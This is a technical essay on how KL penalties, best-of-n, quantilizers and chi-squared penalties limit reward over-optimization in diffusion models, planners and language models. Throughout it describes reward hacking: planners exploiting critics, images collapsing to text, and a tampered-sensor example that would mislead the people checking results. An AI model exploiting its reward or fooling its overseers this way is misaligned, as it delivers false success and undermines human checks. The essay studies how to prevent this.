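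*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Flow-GRPO's results with and without a KL penalty. The generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The two rewards were GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, and a text reward, which measures how accurately software can read the words the prompt asked for. To detect over-optimization, the researchers also rated pictures made from unrelated prompts. They used ImageReward and PickScore, which predict human preferences, and an aesthetic score, which predicts visual appeal.

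| Training | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 0.87 | 22.34 | 5.39 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 4.93 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 5.25 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 5.13 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 5.32 |

The penalty barely lowered the task score and preserved most of the quality that unpenalized training lost. This result seems more favorable to KL penalties than Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, but the two are compatible. In their experiment, a penalized policy would reach a given proxy score at a lower divergence, and past the point where the gold score peaks, lower divergence means a higher gold score. The table compares runs at similar task scores and gives no divergences, so it can't distinguish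 between the two accounts.

The table also cannot show whether the penalty prevented the decline or only delayed it, because each row describes a single end point. All three quality measures score one picture at a time, so they would not detect a loss of variety.

### Reference models that move during training

As training proceeds, comparing a generator with its original version gives an increasingly noisy signal. Several newer methods therefore compare the generator with a recent copy of itself, which they update as a running average:

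new copy = η × old copy + (1 − η) × current model

With η at 0.9, the original weights make up less than 10% of the copy after 22 updates, and less than a billionth after 200. So a penalty for moving away from the copy limits how fast the generator drifts but not how far. Cannell's proposal to retrain planners on their own plans had the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues compared slow and fast copies using the text reward. With a fast copy, the reward rose sooner, but the KL divergence from the original generator became large and unstable, and the pictures ended up as plain words on flat backgrounds. Of the image experiments, this result comes closest to the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, because the reward counted only legible text and enough optimization pressure removed everything else a prompt might describe.

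Their remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator, which stays fixed. They multiply the penalty's weight by each picture's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that training can change bad pictures freely but can't push good ones far. A larger weight slowed learning and generally gave better-looking pictures. The final model scored 0.92 on text, and its ImageReward was 0.87, the same as before training. DiffusionNFT, which relies on a moving copy, scored 0.97 on text, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81.

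Cao and colleagues report an ImageReward of 0.89 for DiffusionNFT on the same task, using a checkpoint from before its quality collapsed and a guidance scale of 4.5. Early stopping and guided sampling can evidently hide most of the damage, so a method's reputation for safety may depend on when its developers stopped training and how they sampled.

### A training step that doesn't know when to stop

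Cao and colleagues also traced one collapse to a small change in the training rule. Each picture has an advantage a, which is positive if it scored better than other pictures for the same prompt. For a good picture, u is the prediction that would reproduce it and v is the generator's current prediction. The ordinary update is proportional to a × (u − v), so it shrinks to zero as the generator learns the picture. The changed rule replaces v with the moving copy's prediction, so it keeps changing the generator after the generator has reached u, until the copy's prediction reaches u too.

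For the first 100 steps, text accuracy rose about as quickly under both rules. But under the variant, ratings on unrelated prompts fell from the start, and text accuracy then collapsed too. The variant ended with a text accuracy of 0.34 and an ImageReward of −1.74, compared with 0.94 and 0.83 under the ordinary rule for good pictures.

Both runs used the same penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original generator, and at that weight it did not prevent the failure. A heavier penalty might have, but the experiment shows that a fixed reference does not by itself rule out the failure.

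Adding a score for the missing quality didn't help either. When Cao and colleagues trained on a mixture of the text reward and PickScore, text accuracy was 0.94, the same as with the text reward alone, but ImageReward was lower, at 0.58 instead of 0.83. The two runs may have differed in length, so this is only a hint that adding a learned score for an omitted value can fail to protect it.

### Guidance inside the reference

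The fixed reference can itself be a guided generator. For a policy π, Cao and colleagues use this identity, in which "guided" and "plain" stand for the probabilities that the original generator gives to a picture with and without extra guidance:

E[r] − β × KL(π, guided) = E[r + β ln(guided/plain)] − β × KL(π, plain)

Staying close to a guided reference is therefore the same as staying close to the plain one while earning an extra reward for pictures that guidance makes more likely. If guidance reached its theoretical target, the extra reward at a scale of γ would be β × (γ − 1) × ln p(y|x), plus a constant. At a scale of 4.5, the optimum would be proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^4.5 × exp(r/β), so guidance and reinforcement learning would each reweight the same prior, p(x).

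The practical benefit of a guided reference is less clear than the algebra. On GenEval, training with a guided reference ended with an ImageReward of 0.97, compared with 0.54 for a plain one. But only the first model was sampled with guidance, which may account for the gap, since the same generator scored 0.92 with guidance and −0.50 without it before training. On the text task, where both models were sampled at a guidance scale of 4.5, the guided reference gave better text accuracy (0.97 against 0.94) but a slightly lower ImageReward (0.79 against 0.83).

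They also tried four guidance scales on the text task. Before training, a model of human preferences rated the generator's pictures −0.76 at a scale of 1, 7.46 at 2, 9.96 at 4.5 and 10.04 at 6. Choosing the highest rating would have meant training at 6, but at that scale the pictures became oversaturated during training and results dropped sharply after 150 steps. Training at 4.5 stayed stable. A guidance scale that is safe for sampling once can be too high when training repeatedly builds on the samples.

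### An aircraft score checked by simulated airflow

All these quality ratings come from learned models, which may share the reward's mistakes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a more independent check, airflow simulations, in *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design*. They designed vehicles and aircraft by reweighting a learned prior over shapes by exp(−λ × predicted cost), where λ is the objective pressure.

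For aircraft, the goal was to minimize the ratio of drag to lift. Optimizing the predicted ratio alone produced shapes with negative lift, which push an aircraft down. Such shapes can score as improvements because a negative ratio is lower than any positive one. With the prior included, the search avoided these failures and reduced the ratio by 28.8% from the starting aircraft. It also reduced vehicle drag by 5.8% while keeping the vehicle recognizable. These gains came from refining familiar shapes, which is where a prior should help most.

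### How a diffusion planner chooses actions

A *diffusion planner* generates a whole sequence of future states, and often actions, the way an image generator produces a picture. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced the best-known early example, Diffuser, in 2022. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

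1. Researchers record an agent's behaviour and cut it into stretches of H time steps. Each stretch is a table, with one column per time step that holds the agent's state and its action.
2. They train a diffusion model to remove noise from these tables. This model is the prior over plans.
3. They train a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward of a plan, with later rewards counting for less. Its output is the proxy score.
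4. To act, the planner fills a table with random noise but sets the first state to the agent's actual state.
5. At each denoising step, the model makes the whole table look more like recorded behaviour. The guidance adds a small change in the direction that raises the critic's prediction fastest.
6. The agent carries out the first action of the finished plan, observes the new state and plans again.

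The target is the tilted distribution again, with plans τ in place of pictures:

p(τ) × exp(s × predicted return of τ)

Denoising works on the whole table at once, so a high reward late in the plan can change the first action. The critic's prediction, like most reward models' scores, has no built-in upper limit.

Lu and colleagues trained and tested more than 6,000 models to find out which design choices matter. Planners worked better when they generated only states and a separate network inferred the actions. Planning states several time steps apart also helped in almost all cases. Most surprisingly, the best method overall used no guidance. It generated several plans and carried out the one that the critic rated highest, which is best-of-n applied to plans.

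The exception was a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to complete several tasks. Most of the recorded behaviour was mediocre, and classifier-free guidance did slightly better than selection. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection is enough when the recordings contain many near-optimal runs. If they are right, guidance matters most when a planner has to improve on the recorded runs, which is also when its plans are least likely to resemble those runs.

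### Stronger pressure and unrealistic plans

Cannell, who had suggested planners of this kind in the 2022 debate, expected stronger guidance to produce plans that had higher utility but were less realistic. The experiments support the prediction about realism, but the prediction about utility holds only for the critic's estimates.

*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of candidate plans in a simulated maze. With a single candidate, the planner often missed the good routes. With 500 or 5,000, it tended to choose plans that were unlike anything in the recordings and whose value the critic had overestimated. For instance, a plan that passed through a wall would look like a shortcut. The chosen plan's estimated value would keep rising with more candidates, even though the agent would hit the wall when it followed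 the plan.

The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 5.2 nats for 500 candidates and 7.5 nats for 5,000. Both are far below the 250 nats of the over-optimized summarization policy. Even mild selection can therefore be too strong when the critic is weak, and a KL budget that is safe for one score may not be safe for another.

Ki and colleagues then built a planner with an explicit penalty for leaving the prior. They trained a small network to choose better starting noise, leaving the diffusion model unchanged, instead of guiding each denoising step. If the sampler adds no fresh noise and takes small enough steps, starting noises and plans correspond one to one. The divergence between two distributions of plans then equals that between the corresponding distributions of noise, which is easy to calculate for bell curves. For example, moving the centre of the noise by m standard deviations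 in one dimension adds m²/2 nats to the divergence, so a shift of two standard deviations adds two nats.

This planner matched or beat the selection planner run with its best number of candidates. In tasks where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, this planner averaged 83.4, compared with 79.9 for the paper's version of the selection planner. In the kitchen tasks, the averages were 81.3 and 74.8.

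The result is good evidence that a penalty for departing from a learned prior can restrain a planner and still leave it effective, but it has two limitations. First, Ki and colleagues by default averaged the log-ratio over the reference's plans instead of the new planner's, the reverse of RLHF, so the optimum is not exactly the tilted distribution. Second, they tried six penalty weights between 0.001 and 50, which researchers can do in a simulator because a failed plan does no harm there.

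### Guidance as a policy improvement step

These experiments show that restrained planning can work, but they don't explain why stronger guidance should raise real returns. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that explains why. The result uses the *advantage* A(s, a) of an action a in a state s, which is the expected gain from taking that action once and then following the reference policy, compared with following the reference policy throughout.

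They consider policies of the form

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × f(A(s, a))^w

where w is the guidance strength and f is any bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The theorem says that such a policy earns at least as much on average as the reference policy π₀, for every w from zero up.

The proof starts from the fact that the reference policy's average advantage is zero in every state, by definition. Multiplying that policy by f moves probability toward actions with higher advantages, so the average can't drop below zero. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy whose average advantage is at least zero in every state does at least as well overall as the reference policy.

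If two actions are equally likely under the reference policy, with advantages of +1 and −1, and f is the exponential function, then at strength w = 1 the policy picks the better action 88% of the time, for an average advantage of 0.76. At w = 3, these rise to 99.8% and 0.995. With this choice of f, the policy is the tilted distribution for a single improvement step, and w equals 1/β.

The theorem guarantees that no guidance strength makes the agent worse than its reference, provided that the advantages are the true ones and the sampler hits its target exactly. An exploit breaks the first assumption because its estimated advantage is high while its true advantage is negative. Guidance then moves probability toward the exploit, and the guarantee no longer holds. Harmful over-optimization must therefore come from errors in the score or the sampler, and the theorem does not bound the size of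 those errors.

In practice, Frans and colleagues use classifier-free guidance, with a label that marks recorded actions as good and w as the guidance scale. In one set of experiments, an action gets the label if its estimated advantage is zero or more. They avoid a separate network that predicts how good an action is, partly because following its gradient might lead to actions it wrongly rates as good.

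In theory, w makes no difference when the label is yes-or-no, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing. Yet Frans and colleagues found that increasing w could still improve performance. That gain must come from the network or the sampler departing from the formula, much as weak guidance improves pictures partly by correcting errors.

The method was compared on 17 simulated tasks with others that used the same value estimates. It was competitive on most tasks and sometimes far ahead. On one robot-arm task it scored 50.0, and the best alternative scored 15.6. It did worse on others, including a maze where it scored 75.0 and two alternatives scored 98.3. Each score is an average over only four training runs, and the scores in that maze varied enormously.

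### Where returns stop rising

In another set of experiments, the network learns to imitate recorded actions, given a goal that the agent later reached, and needs no estimate of value. With a guidance strength of 0, the goal has no effect, and a strength of 1 is ordinary imitation of behaviour that led to the goal. Strengths above 1 exaggerate whatever distinguishes actions that lead to the goal. Frans and colleagues used a strength of 3 for all 24 tasks in their main comparison. The table gives success rates, in percent, for six of them.

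| Task | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, moving point | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Medium maze, four-legged robot | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Maze with teleporters, moving point | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Moving two cubes, from camera images | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Large button puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strength of 3 beat a strength of 1 on 17 of the 24 tasks, tied on four and did worse on three, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. These results measure actual successes rather than the planner's estimated values, so more optimization pressure usually raised real utility over this range.

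The strength beyond which success falls varies between tasks. In finer sweeps, success generally rose with w, but on some tasks it began to fall once w was high enough. Frans and colleagues think the policy had probably moved too far from the recorded behaviour. A two-level planner, in which one policy sets subgoals and another pursues them, showed one of the clearest declines. Its success rate in a large maze fell from 75% at a strength of 1 to 57% at 3, yet on most other tasks it did better at 3 than at 1.

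Finding the right strength takes less compute here than in RLHF. A developer normally has to retrain the model to change β, but can change guidance strength after a single training run. If a deployed agent started to behave strangely, its developer could turn the strength down at once. This supports the premise that developers can find a good strength and keep to it, but only if they can tell when increasing it has stopped helping.

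### Why a planner can't fool a simulated maze

The planning results are stronger evidence for the analogy than any generated image, because the prior covers behaviour and the agent has to act. But they come from small networks with narrow goals. Frans and colleagues trained each policy in at most four hours on one graphics processor and did not test the method outside simulations. Reaching a point in a maze also has an exact definition that the simulator can check, unlike a goal such as running a company well.

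The environments are also closed. Researchers tested each planner in the same kind of maze or kitchen that its recordings came from, so the prior covered the situations the agent met. In an open environment, an agent will reach states for which its reference policy has few or no examples. Staying close to that policy is less reassuring in those states, because the policy may behave poorly there.

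Deception matters most for the comparison with human values. A planner can exploit its critic, but it can't make the simulator record that it reached the exit when it didn't. An exploit shows up as a failed run, so the researchers know to reduce the optimization pressure. In Jenner and Treutlein's example of tampered sensors, the exploit would raise the learned score and also mislead the people checking the results. Their measurements would show success rising with pressure at the settings where true value had collapsed.

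## Choosing a way to limit optimization, and what each guarantees

The experiments so far limited optimization in several ways, including a KL penalty, a cap on the number of candidates and stopping training early. Any of these can produce a good intermediate setting, but their guarantees differ when the score contains an unnoticed exploit. A developer can calculate much of that difference before training.

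### Penalties, budgets and stopping rules

A KL penalty and a *fixed KL budget* both aim at a tilted distribution. With a penalty, the developer chooses β, and how far the policy moves depends on the size of the rewards. With a budget, the developer chooses a divergence in nats, raising β when the measured divergence exceeds it and lowering β when the divergence falls short. Doubling every reward therefore moves a policy trained with a fixed β further from the reference, but does not change a policy trained with a fixed budget.

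With *early stopping*, the developer trains without a penalty, saves copies of the policy during training, rates each copy with a measure that training does not optimize, and keeps the best one. The developer's main choice is which measure to use. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, early stopping worked about as well as a KL penalty, but it does not protect against an exploit that also scores well on the chosen measure.

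### Choosing among samples

Best-of-n draws n samples from the prior and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the user has to choose only n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for its KL divergence from the prior, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long responses.

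Best-of-n also limits harm. The chosen output is one of the n draws, so if harm is never negative, its harm can't exceed the total for all n draws. On average, that total is n times the prior's expected harm. If the prior produces an exploit once in a million draws, best-of-1,000 returns one with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

This limit loosens as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × ε × √n, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on outputs from the prior. The shortfall can grow with √n because a large error on a rare output barely affects the average. If the prior produces an output once in n draws on average, the reward model can overrate it by ε√n while adding only ε² to the average squared error. Best-of-n has a 63% chance of drawing that output, and will keep it if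 it scores highest. With an ε of 0.1 and 10,000 draws, the reward model can overrate such an output by 10 points.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) changes the last step of best-of-n. The user still draws n outputs but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), and so must choose both n and β. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows, the distribution of its outputs approaches the tilted distribution. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove this convergence and point out that the same procedure could sample from the target of classifier-free guidance in a diffusion model.

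With finite n, soft best-of-n is safer than the tilted distribution it approximates, because it can only return an exploit that is among its n draws. In the three-output example, the tilted distribution with β at one third gives the exploit 99% of the time. Soft best-of-1,000 with the same β almost always gives a good output, and its chance of drawing the exploit is about one in 10 billion. The proof by Jiao and colleagues guarantees convergence to the tilted distribution only once n is larger than about e^(2R/β), where R is the range of the scores. In this example that is e⁹⁰, far more draws than anyone could take in practice.

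### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The user chooses a prior and a fraction q, and the procedure can be as simple as this:

1. Draw m outputs from the prior.
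2. Rank them by proxy score.
3. Pick one at random from the top q × m.

With 1,000 draws and a q of 0.01, the system picks one of the top ten.

The main guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the prior's. Let π₀(a) be the prior probability of output a, and Q(a) its probability under an exact quantilizer. If a is outside the top fraction, Q(a) is zero. If a is inside, Q(a) is π₀(a)/q, or less if a straddles the cutoff. So Q(a) is never more than π₀(a)/q, and for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

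Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a)

If the prior's outputs cause $2 of damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer's outputs cause at most $20 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most $200. The proof doesn't use the proxy score, so the bound holds however bad the score is, and for kinds of damage nobody has thought of.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested drawing the samples from a language model that hasn't had any reinforcement learning, but couldn't remember how good the approximation was. The sampling procedure has the same bound. Each of the m draws has at most a 1/(qm) chance of being picked, so the expected cost is at most m × 1/(qm) = 1/q times the prior's.

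A quantilizer's average proxy score is the highest possible for a policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the prior's. To meet this bound for every possible cost, a policy can make no output more than 1/q times as likely as the prior does, because otherwise it would break the bound for a cost that falls only on that output. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under this limit by raising the probability of the top-scoring outputs to the limit and dropping the rest.

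Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses the bound to show what a user gains and risks by lowering q. He splits true value into the proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the prior, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. For example, if the prior's proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is 0.05, the quantilizer's average proxy score is 10 − 5q, and its average true value is at least 10 − 5q − 0.05/q.

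| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the prior itself) | 5.0 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

The guarantee here is best at q = 0.1. To find that setting, the user has to know k, the average loss that the score doesn't record. This is hard, but easier than finding every exploit, because k concerns only ordinary behaviour, which people can audit.

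### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. They propose penalizing the *chi-squared divergence*, which depends on the average ratio between the new and reference probabilities instead of the average log-ratio:

C = Σ π(x) × [π(x)/π₀(x)]

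The divergence is (C − 1)/2. If a policy makes an output a million times as likely, the output's ratio is a million but its log-ratio is only 13.8, so C rises far more than the KL divergence.

C also limits how much a reward model's error can grow under a new policy. If the model's average squared error under the prior is ε², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error under the new policy is at most ε × √C. For example, if ε is 0.1 and C is 25, the average error is at most 0.5 points. A KL budget doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can stay within the budget while putting substantial probability on an output so rare under the prior that the reward model's error on it hardly affected ε.

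The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO, which trains a model directly on people's comparisons. DPO scores each response by β × ln(ratio) and trains the model to score the preferred response higher than the rejected one. χPO uses β × (ratio + ln(ratio)) instead, which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. The user chooses β and the limit at which the algorithm clips the difference in scores.

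The change caps every ratio at the optimum at 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. This is because the values of ratio + ln(ratio) for any two responses differ by at most R/β, and at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, since probabilities add up to one. With a reward range of 5 and a β of one third, the cap is 16, while ratios at the KL-penalized optimum can reach e¹⁵, or about 3 million.

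In the three-output example, the combined penalty makes β much easier to choose. Under a KL penalty, mean true value stays above 4.5 only for β between about 0.45 and 0.74. Under the combined penalty, it stays above 4.5 for every β from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05. The good outputs are about 100 billion times as common as the exploit under the prior. A cap on ratios preserves most of that gap, while the KL penalty's protection depends only on the gap's logarithm.

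Huang and colleagues also prove that χPO comes close to any policy that the comparisons cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to that policy's C, while the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. But their bound on χPO's shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for a range of 5, and they say it is unclear how to find the best β from data. Their theorem also equates true value with whatever explains people's comparisons, so it wouldn't help with Jenner and Treutlein's tampered sensors, where people would prefer the tampered result.

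The table compares the exact versions of these methods by how much each can raise the probability of a single output. R is again the range of the scores.

| Method | What the user chooses | Largest multiple of an output's prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β | e^(R/β) |
| KL budget | Number of nats | No fixed limit |
| Early stopping | A measure for picking the stopping point | No fixed limit |
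| Best-of-n | n | n |
| Soft best-of-n | n and β | n |
| Quantilizer | q | 1/q |
| Chi-squared plus KL penalty | β | 1 + R/β |

### The same 10 nats under different limits

Suppose an exploit scores higher than every other output and has a prior probability p of one in a million. Each method gets a budget of 10 nats.

For a KL budget alone, the cheapest way to give the exploit a probability P is to shrink all the other outputs by the same factor. The divergence is then

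P × ln(P/p) + (1 − P) × ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)]

When P is 0.76, the two terms are about 10.3 and −0.3, which add up to 10 nats. So the policy can produce the exploit 76% of the time and stay within the budget.

With best-of-n, ln n − 1 equals 10 when n is e¹¹, or about 60,000. The chance that at least one draw is the exploit is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^60,000, or 5.8%.

A quantilizer makes each output in its top fraction q 1/q times as likely as under the prior, so its divergence from the prior is ln(1/q). This is 10 nats when q is e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The exploit's probability then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶/q, or 2.2%.

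For the chi-squared divergence, a limit of e¹⁰ on C keeps the KL divergence at or below 10 nats, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The exploit alone contributes P²/p to C, so this limit keeps P at or below 15%.

| Limit | Exploit with prior probability 10⁻⁶ | Exploit with prior probability 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 10 nats | up to 76% | up to 39% |
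| C of at most e¹⁰ | up to 15% | up to 0.015% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 5.8% | 0.000006% |
| Quantilizer with q = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2% | 0.000002% |

A KL budget limits the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the prior's, while a quantilizer limits the ratio for every output. The policy that produces the exploit 76% of the time makes it about 760,000 times as likely as the prior does. The logarithm of that ratio is only 13.5, and the slightly negative log-ratios of all the other outputs bring the average down to 10. The quantilizer can't make any output more than 22,000 times as likely. If the exploit becomes a million times rarer under the prior, its probability under the quantilizer also falls a millionfold, but the maximum probability the KL budget allows only halves.

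The 76% is an upper bound, which a KL-penalized policy reaches if the other outputs all score about the same and s times the exploit's score advantage is about 15. If the other outputs differ in quality, the policy may use some of its KL budget on ordinary improvements. In the three-output example, a policy with a budget of 10 nats produces the exploit 23% of the time, compared with about two times in a billion for a quantilizer with the same divergence. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of outputs, so an exploit that scores a million points is no more likely to be chosen than one that scores fifteen.

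The caps apply to excellent outputs as well as exploits. If the top-scoring output is a cure for a disease, the quantilizer still produces it only 2.2% of the time.

The guidance sweeps show that pictures can improve at moderate pressure, which supports limiting pressure in general but doesn't establish which of these limits a developer should use. Exact classifier guidance also caps how much more likely a picture can become than it was under the prior. KL-penalized training may lack such a cap, and an agent trained this way with an open-ended reward does lack one. Guidance multiplies each picture's prior probability by confidence^s, where s is the guidance scale, and divides by Z, the prior's average of confidence^s. Confidence never exceeds 1, so no picture becomes more than 1/Z times as likely. If one picture in 1,000 is a corgi that the classifier recognizes with full confidence, Z is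 at least 0.001 and the cap is at most 1,000, whatever the guidance scale. Good guided pictures are therefore evidence about a system that resembles a quantilizer in this respect.

### Objections to quantilizers

How well a quantilizer's bound protects against harm depends on its prior. Suppose fraud makes up one in 1,000 attempts to make money in a prior learned from people's behaviour, and fraud scores highest. A 0.001-quantilizer then commits fraud every time without violating its bound. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of prior and does badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

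A quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the assumption that the hidden part of true value is never positive. If ordinary actions have large unseen harms offset by large unseen benefits, a quantilizer might multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. Carey shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the prior has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses are bounded, either imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* treats the unlimited case as the realistic one for a fully general autonomous agent, and leaves open whether quantilizers suit any important narrower task.

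One reply is to improve the prior, for example by removing known frauds from the examples. Taylor also suggested quantilizing for low impact only within a restricted domain. The other methods have the same problem. Best-of-1,000 would commit fraud in 63% of attempts, and a KL penalty is small for anything the reference already does. Michael Cohen and colleagues make a related argument about KL penalties toward learned imitations of people.

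Another objection is that hard tasks need a small q, which weakens the bound. With a q of one in a million, a quantilizer could cause a million times the prior's expected harm. That worst case requires all the prior's harm to lie in the top-scoring fraction, and if harm is unrelated to the score, expected harm stays the same at any q. But the two may well be related, because a harmful shortcut is often an easy way to score highly. Training the prior on more skilled work is a better answer. If a good solution then turns up once in 10 draws instead of once in 10,000, a q of 0.1 is enough. That assumes the more skilled prior isn't also better at causing harm.

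A system that only needs to do well enough could also build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI replies that building a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily a good way to sample from the top of a distribution. If people would build one in one case out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 10,000. This bound is reassuring only if building a maximizer is rare in the prior.

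The bound covers only a single choice. Quantilizing each of T choices separately can multiply the harm of some sequences by (1/q)^T. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard model of sequential decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Tests on agents and language models

Carey tested quantilizers on three small control tasks in which the agent's reward differed from the true goal. In a driving task, the reward was how far right the car was, while the true goal was to finish quickly. In a hopping task, the reward was how far the robot leaned forward. In a pinball game, it was the score, including points earned by trapping the ball indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of recorded human runs.

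In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents exploited the reward and did badly on the true goal, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Lack of data may be one reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only four games.

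For language models, the evidence comes from related methods. *Quark* (2022) sorts a model's own outputs into quantiles by reward and trains on them over several rounds. Training only on the top quantile made text less toxic than training on all quantiles, but considerably less fluent and varied. The researchers suspected overfitting. Repeated rounds also loosen the bound. If each round samples from the top fifth of the previous round's outputs, five rounds can make an output up to 5⁵, or 3,125, times as likely as it was under the original model.

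*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied selection with proxy reward models trained on a gold model's preferences. True reward under best-of-n eventually fell as the number of draws increased. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline. When the proxy consistently conflicted with the true reward, not optimizing worked best. Choosing the setting still requires some measurement of true reward, as early stopping does.

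*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score instead of limiting the distribution. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain, then applies best-of-n to the adjusted scores. The researchers trained the penalty only on a set of grade-school maths problems and tested it on harder maths and general reasoning as well. A developer could combine such a penalty with any of the limits above. The penalty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong, and the estimate can be low for an exploit that the model scores wrongly.

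## Checking whether the score is bounded and how its errors are spread

A policy can use most of its KL budget to make one very rare output more likely, as the comparison at 10 nats showed. The damage depends on how far the score of such an output can exceed its true value. A policy gains little from producing rare outputs if the errors on them stay small, but the gain can exceed any KL penalty if errors grow quickly as outputs get rarer.

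### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution of errors is the probability that an error exceeds x, for large x. The table compares a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1 with a power law in which this probability is 1/x³.

| Error larger than | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.1% |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.01% |

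An error of 20 is about 10⁶⁵ times rarer than an error of 10 under the bell curve, but only eight times rarer under the power law.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every a above zero. All other distributions are *light-tailed*. The distinction matters because the formula for the tilted distribution divides by Z, the prior's average of exp(s × score). If the score is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every pressure s above zero, so KL-penalized training has no optimum, however large β is.

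### High reward at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this means for true value. They write the proxy score as true value plus error, and measure the tails of all three over texts that the reference policy generates.

Their first proof builds a policy in three steps.

1. Choose a number c and a much larger threshold t.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all outputs that score above t until they add up to c/t.
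3. Scale down the probabilities of all other outputs to make room.

The favoured outputs score at least t and appear with probability c/t, so they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(score > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 under the two distributions above.

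| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law (nats) | KL, bell curve (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

The average score rises by about 15 points in every power-law row, and a larger c would raise it further.

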